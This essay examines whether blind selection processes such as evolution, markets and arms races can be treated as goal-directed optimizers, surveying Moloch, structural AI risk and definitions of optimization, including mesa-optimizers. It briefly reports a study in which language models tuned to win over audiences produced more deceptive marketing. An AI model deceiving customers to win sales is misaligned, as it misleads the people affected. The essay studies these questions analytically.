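# Whether blind selection processes can be treated as optimizers with goals

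## What is claimed when competition is said to want something

Natural selection, market competition and arms races produce results that look intended. Flowers fit their pollinators, a town's shops stock roughly as much bread as the town eats, and rival armies end up with much the same weapons, yet nobody planned the overall result. People often describe such processes as if they had intentions, saying that evolution wants offspring, the market wants cheap labour, or the arms race wants speed. Biologists, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this language is harmless shorthand, a useful way of predicting things, or a mistake. The same disagreement now appears in discussions of artificial intelligence, where some writers expect competition between companies and states to push the technology against human interests, whatever the people involved want.

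An influential version of that worry is "Meditations on Moloch", an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander published in July 2014. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice children. Alexander took him from the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* (2025) counts 39 uses of the name there. Ginsberg asks what broke open people's skulls and ate their imagination, and answers that it was Moloch. Alexander turns this into a question about institutions, asking who keeps a system going if everyone hates it.

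One of his examples is an imaginary country with two rules. Every person must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks either rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, everyone else must unite to kill that person. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate the rules, but they obey and enforce them because they expect the others to kill them if they don't. The shocks would end if everyone stopped at once, but anyone who stopped alone would be killed.

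In his other example, a few rats land on an island full of food and have time to compose works of art. They breed until the island holds as many as it can feed, and from then on some of each generation must starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct.

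Nobody in either story wants the outcome. Alexander writes that nobody literally thinks an ancient Carthaginian demon causes everything, but that treating the system as an agent is useful because it "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent". A reader who looks for someone who wants the shocks finds no one. Alexander goes beyond this modest claim by the end of the essay, where he writes that the current rulers of the universe, including Moloch, "want us dead, and with us everything we value", and proposes to defeat them and take their place.

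### Selection with no end in view

The name Moloch covers two different mechanisms. In the country of shocks, people comply because they foresee punishment. Nobody has to die for the system to last, and while everyone obeys, there are no differences in behaviour for selection to act on. The rats need no foresight. Some leave more descendants than others, and the descendants resemble them, so the makeup of the population changes.

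Only the island is plainly a selection process in the exact sense biologists use. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) drew three conditions for evolution by natural selection from Darwin: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour; those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness is heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes this as perhaps the most cited summary of the conditions. Lewontin regarded them as applying at every level of biological organization.

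Selection can also occur outside biology if we define it a little more loosely, as a process in which things vary, are copied or retained at different rates because of how they differ, and pass the differences on. "Retained" includes firms, which may have no offspring but can stay in business while others fail. "Because of how they differ" excludes luck. If a flood drowns half the rats at random and happens to kill most of those with a particular trait, the mix of traits changes without selection.

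The arithmetic is short. Let $p_i$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, and $W_i$ its fitness, meaning the expected number of copies or offspring that a member of the type leaves. Let $\overline{W}$ be mean fitness, the average over the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the rule for the next generation's share, $p_i'$:

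$$p_i' = \frac{p_i W_i}{\overline{W}}$$

Suppose half the rats scrounge full-time and half still make art, and a scrounger leaves two offspring on average while an artist leaves one. Mean fitness is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. The scroungers' share of the next generation is $0.5 \times 2 / 1.5$, or about 0.67, and the artists' is $0.5 \times 1 / 1.5$, or about 0.33. If the two fitnesses stay fixed, the ratio of scroungers to artists doubles every generation, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1. Even if scroungers begin as one rat in a hundred, they are a majority after seven generations.

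Every quantity on the right-hand side of the rule describes the present generation. No term represents a future state of the population, a target, or the distance left to go, even though an observer who saw several such islands start from different mixes and all end without art might well conclude that something was steering them there. If a change of climate made art the more fertile habit, the shares would immediately start moving the other way. A type whose share is zero stays at zero, however well it would have done, because the rule only redivides the population among types that already exist.

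In Alexander's traps, fitness usually depends on what everybody else is doing. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a large population plays it in random pairs, cooperators have below-average fitness whatever the current mix, so their share shrinks every generation. The population approaches universal defection, where each member does worse than in a population of cooperators. This result follows from the same one-line rule, which still has no term for where the population is heading.

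The rule also doesn't specify a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether the shares change because defectors have more children or because people notice that defection pays and switch to it, and says the choice makes little difference at this level of abstraction. So a selection process can be made up of creatures that think and plan and still be blind, as long as no part of it represents the outcome towards which the whole tends. For example, a garment maker may deliberately cut wages to match a cheaper rival, but nobody needs to have planned the industry of sweatshops that results.

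### Three things the sentence can mean

Someone who says "competition wants AI companies to skip safety tests" may be making any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

The claim that competition wants something may be a figure of speech. If so, the speaker should be able to restate it without the wanting, for example by saying that companies that skip tests release products sooner, win customers as a result, and so grow or find imitators. The absence of an agent is no objection to this claim, because the speaker never asserted one. But the restatement could still be wrong. Customers might prefer companies that test, testing might take so little time that skipping it gains nothing, or the companies that skip tests might grow for some other reason. In an October 2025 paper, whose abstract Language Log reprints, Batu El and James Zou optimized language models to win over simulated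 audiences and found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. They call this "Moloch's Bargain", a harmless figure of speech because the findings don't depend on the god it names.

The claim may instead be a model. The speaker does not believe that competition has desires, but holds that it behaves as if it did and that forecasts based on this assumption are accurate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of prediction the intentional stance. This is a bolder claim than the figure of speech because it covers cases that nobody has yet examined. If competition behaves as if it wants companies to skip tests, it should lead them to find another way when a regulator blocks the first, and it should return to its course after a disturbance. If companies adapt to the regulation and the pressure does not reappear elsewhere, that counts against the model.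 It also counts against the model if a plain causal explanation predicts just as well, since treating competition as an agent then adds nothing. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's examples and finds that most of them do not turn out as the model predicts.

Alexander can reply that four things hold the traps back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters in order to win, and coordination. His coffee growers cannot let quality slip too far or Americans will stop buying. That restraint disappears if the growers get a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers who don't know about it. This is sensible economics, but if poisoned coffee confirms that Moloch is at work and clean coffee confirms that a restraint is holding, no outcome could count against the model. The model makes testable predictions only when its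 user says in advance which restraints hold where, and much of the prediction then comes from the list of restraints.

The strongest claim is that competition is literally an agent, a system that uses information to choose among options in pursuit of a goal. This could be true even if no part of the process had that goal, since people want things that their neurons do not. But choosing requires options to compare, information about what each would lead to, and a standing preference that decides between them. If the process as a whole lacks these, that counts against the literal claim. The update rule has none of them. Two types with the same share and the same present fitness get the same next share, even if one of them will ruin the population in ten generations. Real markets and arms races contain more than the update rule, so this does not rule out the literal claim in every case, but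 anyone who makes it has to point to something that selection alone does not supply.

Few people defend the literal claim when asked directly. It tends to appear with a change of tone, as in Alexander's last pages. Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series on otherness and control in the age of advanced AI, finds something near it among accelerationists, people who favour faster technological development with few restraints. Some of them speak of a "thermodynamic will of the universe", and a few profess allegiance to the techno-capitalist machine wherever it goes. Carlsmith answers that such talk moves from claims about what wins to claims about what ought to win. He adds that if the universe has a thermodynamic will, it is presumably a will to entropic noise, which will come about without anyone's help.

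### Why the reading matters for AI

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from AI that arises from incentives and competition among many actors rather than from one system's or one person's intent. Under the test proposed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a harm is not structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it.

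The idea goes back at least to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which argues that the usual division of risks into misuse and accidents leaves something out. The paper compares the matter to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Its main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

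This crash is an awkward example by the test that Shah and colleagues propose, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can answer that they mean the level of risk, not the single event, because some other team under the same pressures would have skipped some other precaution. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category defined by how much structural causes matter has vague boundaries.

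That answer is a forecast, and how far to trust it depends on which of the three claims one accepts. Someone who accepts only the figurative reading needs evidence for the forecast in each case. They would ask which teams gain by disabling a safeguard and who would notice, then try to change those facts through regulation and legal liability, the usual domestic tools. Someone who uses the as-if model expects that if disabling the brakes is forbidden, teams will cut corners on sensor maintenance or hours of test driving instead. They would therefore consider a rule about brakes a poor remedy and prefer to make the race itself less rewarding. Someone who believes in a literal Moloch expects it to resist and to target the regulator next, so they will look for a way to defeat it.

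Alexander's own remedy is of this last kind. He wants to install a "Gardener" over the entire universe, a single power that optimizes for human values and that no competitor can displace. As Carlsmith points out, this means accepting a substantial risk of tyranny, and Alexander wrote earlier in the essay that perfect central coordination risks a Stalin. He argues that any smaller garden will lose to outsiders who sacrifice more. This argument does not require competition to have real goals, only that it always behave as if it did. If it behaves that way only sometimes, the case for a Gardener is much weaker.

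Zwetsloot and Dafoe look instead to norms and institutions that change many actors' behaviour together. They present this as difficult, since the parties need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. States have managed it before, at least for a while, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

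The kind of competition matters as well as the strength of the claim. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* lists selection pressures among its risk factors, because the way people train, choose and deploy AI agents can favour undesirable behaviour. That resembles the island of rats. Military rivalry is often closer to the country of shocks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Such a race can start without any state perishing, since each can act on what it expects of the others. A treaty that changes those expectations may therefore work quickly, but it would not change the outcome for the rats.

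Experts take the danger of competition seriously but do not seem to regard it as unbeatable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over five years. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 5. The experts put its chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if present practices continue. With pragmatic mitigations, they still put five risks above 10%, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. Still, the experts would hardly have expected these mitigations to help that much if they had pictured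 competition as an adversary able to get round every obstacle.

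## What counts as an optimizer, and whether selection does

Researchers who study the risks of AI use "optimizer" both for an adversary that could get round every obstacle and for much weaker things, such as natural selection. Philosophers of biology had already argued for decades over the related term "goal-directed". The rival definitions differ mainly in whether they depend only on a system's behaviour, meaning where it ends up and whether it still gets there after someone interferes, or require something particular to happen inside it.

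Four cases show the differences. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F. A population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic because a few resistant cells survive the drug and multiply. The price of wheat jumps when a port closes, then falls back as buyers economize and sellers send grain by other routes. Only the bacteria undergo selection. The price of wheat can fall back even if every seller stays in business and none of them copies another.

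### Getting to the same place

In 1977, the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a behavioural account of goal-directedness, which Okasha re-examines in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). Nagel required plasticity, meaning that the system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points. He also required persistence, meaning that the system makes compensating adjustments to stay on course despite disturbances. His standard example was the human body, which holds the water content of the blood at about 90%.

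The marble qualifies on a loose reading of these two properties, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and rolls back if someone nudges it. Nagel did not want to count it, so he added a requirement called orthogonality, which excludes processes that simply follow from a simple physical law. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure. Roughly, the thing disturbed and the thing that compensates must be able to vary independently, so that matching them takes some arrangement. The marble fails because its position in the bowl fixes the force on it. The kidneys pass because how much water a person drinks does not by itself fix what they do, since they might be diseased. The thermostat also passes, because cold weather has no effect on a furnace until someone connects the two. The wheat price seems to pass as well.

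The bacteria are harder to classify. They show plasticity, since different mutations can produce resistance from many starting mixes. If an experimenter dilutes the resistant cells with sensitive ones, the resistant share climbs again, which looks like persistence, but nothing in the population compensates for the dilution. The same births and deaths continue from a new starting point, as the marble keeps rolling after it is moved. If a resistant cell leaves two descendants under the drug and a sensitive cell leaves one, the resistant share rises by about 17 percentage points in the next generation when it starts at 50%, but by less than one point when it has been diluted to 1%. A furnace runs longer when the house is colder, whereas the resistant share rises more slowly from 1% than from 50%, even though it is further from the end state.

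This supports Okasha, who writes that, given Darwinism, we must reject the idea that evolution is goal-directed in any sense, although the organisms it produces may be. He also doubts that any purely behavioural definition of goal-directedness can work. Such definitions do not easily exclude the marble, and they cannot single out one goal among the many end states that fit the same behaviour. They also do not easily account for a goal that no longer exists, as when a salmon swims towards a home stream that has dried up.

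### How small a target the process hits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replaced the yes-or-no question with a quantity, which he called optimization power. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a set of possible outcomes, $\Omega$, and a ranking of them from worse to better. He counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, $x$, and compares that number with the total:

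$$\text{power}(x) = \log_2 \frac{|\Omega|}{|\{y \in \Omega : y \succeq x\}|}$$

Here $y \succeq x$ means $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$, and the logarithm gives the power in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the power is $\log_2(8/2) = 2$ bits. If only one outcome in a million were at least as good as the result, the power would be about 20 bits.

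Suppose a bacterium resists a drug only if it has one particular letter at each of ten places in its DNA. With four possible letters at each place, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, combinations, so a population that reaches the right one has hit a 20-bit target. But if nine of the letters were already right before anyone used the drug, the population only had to reach one of four combinations, and the score falls to 2 bits. For this reason, *How to measure optimisation power* argues that "random tries" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the tries are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the action. We can often imagine a person doing nothing, but it is less obvious what it would mean for natural selection to do nothing. The default could be random DNA, last year's bacteria, or this year's bacteria with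 every cell reproducing equally.

The score also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, so the marble can score higher than the thermostat without being the more powerful optimizer. If we divide the bowl into 1,024 patches of equal area and rank lower patches above higher ones, the marble scores 10 bits for ending in the lowest. If the house could have been at any temperature within a 64-degree range, the thermostat scores only 4 bits for keeping it within a 4-degree band.

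Yudkowsky argues that a high score is not enough to make something an optimizer. We don't need to attribute a desire for heads to a coin that always lands heads, because we can just say that it always lands heads. Describing a process as optimization is useful when we cannot predict its steps but can predict a narrow final result. The marble doesn't meet this condition, because mechanics predicts its whole path. The bacteria fit it better, since a doctor may confidently expect resistance without knowing which mutation will produce it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the condition depends on the observer's knowledge as well as the system, so a mind that could follow every cell would not need to describe the bacteria as "optimizing".

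For selection, the ranking is a bigger problem than the baseline. If the population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defectors spread until nobody cooperates, has 1,023 members, it can contain anything from 0 to 1,023 defectors, so there are 1,024 possible outcomes. If outcomes with more defectors rank higher, universal defection scores 10 bits. If outcomes are ranked by the members' average payoff instead, in a version of the game where each extra cooperator raises the average, universal defection is the worst outcome and scores zero. Yudkowsky would infer the ranking from the system's past behaviour and keep it only if it predicted new behaviour, which favours the ranking by defectors. But if "preferred" just means "whatever spreads", this is close to saying that a coin prefers heads because it landed heads.

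In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky considers three gene variants that cannot be ranked, because A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A. He says that a population cycling through these variants is not optimizing anything. He otherwise counts natural selection as optimization, and says in a comment that he speaks of "optimization processes" rather than optimizers partly to cover it. He still calls evolution stupid by human standards, because he defines intelligence as efficient optimization and evolution uses enormous amounts of time and material.

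### A small target from a wide basin

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) identifies optimization by robustness rather than improbability. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere within a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations.

His clearest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, $x = 1$, and repeatedly shifts $x$ in the direction that makes $(x^2 - 2)^2$ smaller. The slope of that function is $4x(x^2 - 2)$, which is $-4$ at the start, so with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. The guesses gradually rise to about 1.414. If someone overwrites $x$ while the program is running, it usually still reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong one. A negative guess, however, is outside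 the basin and ends at minus the square root of two.

A satellite is not an optimizing system, because if something knocks it off course, it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap, an example Flint takes from Daniel Filan, is not one either. It keeps water in the bottle, but if a drop gets out, nothing brings the drop back. A marble rolling down a slope does qualify, and Flint accepts this because he thinks optimization comes in degrees. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the marble to the bottom lets the system overcome a barrier across the slope, so it optimizes more robustly.

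Flint also argues that an optimizing system need not contain a part that does the optimizing. A tree can regrow after someone cuts it off at the base, yet no single part directs its growth. Natural selection may explain how trees came to exist, but it does not make this particular tree grow. Flint compares asking which part optimizes to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. On this view, a market or an arms race could be an optimizing system even if there is no optimizer behind it.

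The bacteria satisfy the definition as long as the drug is present. The basin contains every mix with enough resistant cells to survive chance losses, and the target set contains the mixes in which nearly all cells are resistant. A population with no resistant cells, and no mutation that could produce one, is outside the basin. But Flint's definition applies to a closed physical system, so the drug has to be part of the system. If the doctor stops the drug, and resistance slows a cell's growth, sensitive cells take over again. Resistance was therefore the target of the bacteria and the drug together. A robot may store its target in memory, where a tiny change can give it a different target. Flint calls this property retargetability. The bacteria have no such memory, so anyone who wants to redirect them has to change their surroundings.

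The two behavioural definitions can disagree about the same population. Flint allows the target set to be a loop, if the system returns to it after a disturbance. If variants A, B and C replace one another in a stable cycle, the population could be an optimizing system by Flint's definition, but by Yudkowsky's it would optimize nothing.

In a critical review posted beneath Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy points out that Flint has described what mathematicians call an attractor, a set of states that a system approaches from many starting conditions. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) also treats convergence on an attractor as the characteristic behaviour of optimization. Kosoy objects that Flint's definition is too broad. Under it, "optimization risks" would include pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, which optimizes for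 higher temperatures. These dangers call for quite different remedies from those that a hostile AI would require. She also argues that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer towards its goal in a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

Flint can accept most of this. He says that only some optimizing systems are goal-directed agents. A broad category is fine as long as nobody treats all its members alike. The objection applies to someone who shows that competition has an attractor and then expects competition to behave like a strategist.

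It is less clear that selection fails Kosoy's own test. The same process of births and deaths can produce resistance to one drug in one hospital and to another drug elsewhere, with no advance information about which drug is coming. The rule for updating each variant's share of the population has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence and then divides by the average. So a population accumulates something like information about the conditions it has lived through. But it cannot run a small trial to find out which drug comes next, or use what it has accumulated to work out the effects of a drug it has not encountered.

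### Search, and an objective that the system contains

Looking inside the system avoids some of these difficulties. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process follows an evolved program, mainly a genetic one, that encodes an endpoint, and that the process stops when it reaches that endpoint. On that view, a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed, but the evolution of frogs is not, because there is no program for it. Okasha doubts that the genome is a program, since gene activity depends so heavily on surroundings. He thinks a more promising version would require an inner state that represents the end state and helps bring it about. If the processes that biologists call goal-directed turn out to have no such state in common, he would conclude that people project goals onto them.

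*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the best-known internal definition of an optimizer in AI safety. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Producing good results isn't enough to meet this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in, but the optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would. One can always invent an objective that a thing's behaviour maximizes, but for a bottle cap that objective would be to behave like a bottle cap, which doesn't help predict anything.

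Under this definition, a training algorithm and the neural network it produces can both be optimizers, and their objectives might differ. The algorithm searches through possible settings of the network for ones that do well on a task. The network may itself search through plans for ones that serve an objective of its own, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. Their example is evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced humans, who pursue other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

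The illustration fits the definition poorly. Natural selection is something like a search through variants, but no part of a bacterial population contains a function that assigns scores to cells. The cells divide or die, and biologists calculate their fitness. A programmer who imitates evolution on a computer usually does write such a function into the code, and that program fully satisfies the definition. Hubinger and colleagues seem aware of this mismatch, because they say in a footnote that the comparison is an evocative analogy that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny.

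Applied to the four cases, the definitions give these results:

| Case | Plasticity, persistence and orthogonality | Optimization power | Optimizing system | Search with an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No, it follows from a simple physical law | Scores some bits, but mechanics predicts it without a goal | Yes, weakly | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Scores some bits, but the wiring explains as much | Yes, until it breaks | No, it may store a target but does not search |
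| Bacteria becoming resistant | Doubtful, since nothing compensates for disturbances | Yes, given a consistent ranking and a baseline | Yes, while the drug is present | No, there is a search but no stored objective |
| Wheat price after a shock | Apparently yes | Depends on the ranking and on what the observer can predict | Yes, unless the shock ruins too many sellers | Not the market as a whole, though traders may qualify |

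### Selection and control

The thermostat and the bacteria fail the last test for opposite reasons. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski thinks that "optimizer" has been used for two different ideas. He uses "selection" for processes that can try any option, get direct feedback on how good it is, and then try another. One attempt does not affect the value of the next, and only the final choice matters. This meaning is broader than the one in biology, because it includes a program that tunes a neural network, although nothing in the program reproduces. A heat-seeking missile is an example of "control". It follows only one path, every move affects what it can do next, and it gets full feedback only when it is too late to use it.

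A selector's power is easier to measure than a controller's because we can count the selector's options and see their scores. To judge how well a controller has done, we have to imagine what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Demski arranges his examples by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors and no way to act. A thermostat can sense and act, and it corrects the temperature when it drifts. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, though no single place in it represents a target. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but it probably calculates its course from formulas instead of searching through alternatives. It therefore doesn't meet the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, even though it represents exactly what it is meant to hit. A chess program is a controller, since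 each move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program.

He also considers whether the difference is one between offline and online methods. An offline method can make any number of bad attempts before it produces a good result, while an online method has to do acceptably well throughout. This seemed to him the best definition so far, but evolution is a counterexample. He regards it as obviously a case of selection, yet it runs online, because every generation has to survive.

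A reader replied that evolution has most of the marks of control. It gets poor feedback, each step depends on earlier ones, and it cannot go back. It cannot reach most possible organisms, and it never produces a final output separate from the process itself. The only exception the reader granted was that evolution tries many variants in parallel. This description seems right, but the exception is a large one, since a missile cannot send out a thousand versions of itself and continue with the best. A controller also needs something to control and the means to control it, and a bacterial population has no sensor that detects its own decline and no response for such a sensor to trigger.

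Demski suggests at the end that the two words may separate kinds of analysis more than kinds of thing. If we ask which strain a hospital's antibiotics will leave behind, we treat the bacteria as a search and care about its result. If we ask whether the bacteria will survive the treatment, we treat them as a controller, because every generation matters and extinction is final. A process can do well as a search but badly as a controller. On Alexander's island, for example, selection is very good at finding the rats that scrounge most but does nothing to prevent a famine.

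Search processes also differ in whether they test options in the world or in a map of it, such as a drawing, a simulation or a thought. An engineer, for example, rejects most bridge designs on paper. One objection is that people do all their searching in a map. Someone looking for an ice cream stand in a park combines what they see, what they remember and what their phone shows into a single mental picture, then decides where to walk. Even if that is true of people, it cannot be true of a population of bacteria, which has no such picture, so selection can reject a variant only after the variant exists.

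### Wanting without a mind

More recently, Yudkowsky has emphasised steering. *The Road to Wanting* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes "wantlike" behaviour, which requires robust and dynamic steering towards a particular destination. A rock rolling down a mountain doesn't show it, but if an object rolling down kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, Yudkowsky and Soares would begin to say that it behaved as if it wanted to be lower. A thermostat shows the simplest form of wantlike behaviour but lacks the other parts of planning, since it does not predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater for ever.

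They think evolution repeatedly produces animals with more of these abilities because general strategies work against more obstacles. Their example is a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow and goes in to inspect before taking it inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside, she dragged it back and inspected again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

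Yudkowsky and Soares describe natural selection as an optimization process, but they warn against confusing an optimizer with what it produces. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue wanted fame, while Deep Blue only steered the game on the chessboard. Similarly, natural selection retained genes that kept organisms alive in the past, but those genes can kill in a new environment.

Their ravine is also a fair test of selection. Suppose that two mutations together would defeat a drug, but either one alone weakens the cell. Cells with one mutation tend to die out before they acquire the other, so the population stays vulnerable unless a cell happens to acquire both in time. If each mutation helps a little, the population easily acquires both. So selection gets past some obstacles because it has many variants to work with, but gets stuck at others that even a simple planner could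 get past. An AI company can avoid getting stuck if it foresees the benefit of making two costly changes together, but that foresight belongs to the company rather than to selection.

### Whether there is a fact to measure

All these definitions assume that there is a fact about whether, or to what degree, a system has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure this objectively. They criticize, among others, a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is goal-directed towards a measure of success to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it maximizes that measure. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores much higher than one that wanders at random.

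Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the cheese is not a well-defined goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger, and its path through the maze is consistent with all of these. The method also tends to treat each agent as if alone. When two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, the best move for each depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Such interdependence is usual in markets and in any selection process where a type's success depends on how common the others are.

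They do not think looking inside a system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals, because the program may have been bad at reading weights, as they partly concede. There may also have been no goal to find, since a network that only sorts data usually has no objective of its own under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

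Their broader conclusion is that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the model we chose for it. This seems correct for selection, but some answers are still better than others. Once someone has specified an end state, a baseline and a range of disturbances, an experiment can test whether the bacteria return to that end state. It can't determine which specification to use. For example, "Competition wants AI companies to skip safety tests" might mean that competition favours skipping tests, releasing products sooner or winning customers. While tests are slow and customers don't ask about them, all three readings predict that companies will skip them. But if testing becomes quick, releasing products sooner is no longer a reason to skip it, and if customers begin to demand testing, winning customers becomes a reason to do it.

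## Dennett's stances and purposes that no mind holds

If whether a system has a goal depends partly on the model an observer chooses, the observer needs some standard for choosing. Daniel Dennett worked on one for decades. In his view, we may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires whenever that lets us predict what it does, as with a chess computer. He also used the language of intentions for natural selection, which he called Mother Nature, but many philosophers and some biologists disagree with this usage.

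### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines an opponent trying to work out a chess computer's next move. The opponent could take the physical stance and predict the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, someone could trace the energy through every circuit until the printer typed a reply, though nobody would try. A repairman needs this stance because no other can predict a breakdown, such as the failure of a flooded machine whose program is sound.

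From the design stance, the opponent ignores the circuits and assumes every part works as designed. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. Similarly, a typist expects a bell to ring as the typewriter carriage nears the margin. The stance relies on the idea of function, or what a part is for, and its predictions fail when a part breaks.

By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. A human player's best hope was the intentional stance, which meant asking what move would be most rational given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the information the machine had. For example, if the machine had a record of its opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, its best move might differ from its best move against a stranger. This stance assumes both that the machine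 works and that its program is good, so it also fails when a working machine runs a flawed program.

Dennett thinks it doesn't matter whether the chess computer really has beliefs, because we make the same prediction whether we talk about its beliefs or its store of information. Anyone may refuse to take the intentional stance towards the computer, but they would then have to "accept its checkmates".

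Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when we have reason to think a thing is well designed but cannot practically predict its behaviour from its design or physics. Suppose travellers find things moving about and multiplying on a distant planet. If these creatures evolved by natural selection, they should respond to common dangers in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can therefore work out what the creatures need, attribute suitable beliefs and desires to them, and predict their behaviour, even if they are nothing like people.

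In this example, natural selection is the travellers' reason for treating the creatures as rational. Dennett's two conditions don't obviously support the further step of treating selection itself as rational. Nobody designed natural selection, so we have no reason to expect it to be well designed for anything. Population geneticists can also often predict its course from a short rule about who leaves how many offspring.

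### Patterns that someone could bet on

Some critics thought beliefs ascribed in this way were only useful fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending a rule for the stripes takes far fewer. If printing errors flip twenty dots, the sender can add a list of exceptions at about ten bits each, for a total of about 200 bits plus the rule. The saving shrinks as the noise grows, and a picture of pure noise allows none. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

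People often don't need to list the exceptions to a pattern. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for few. If both patterns are real, both gamblers get rich, even though they disagree about which dots are noise. Astrologers also see patterns in events, but Dennett says nobody has ever got rich by betting on those, "only by selling the patterns to others". Someone who says competition wants a certain outcome, but can explain away every other outcome, is in the same position as the astrologers.

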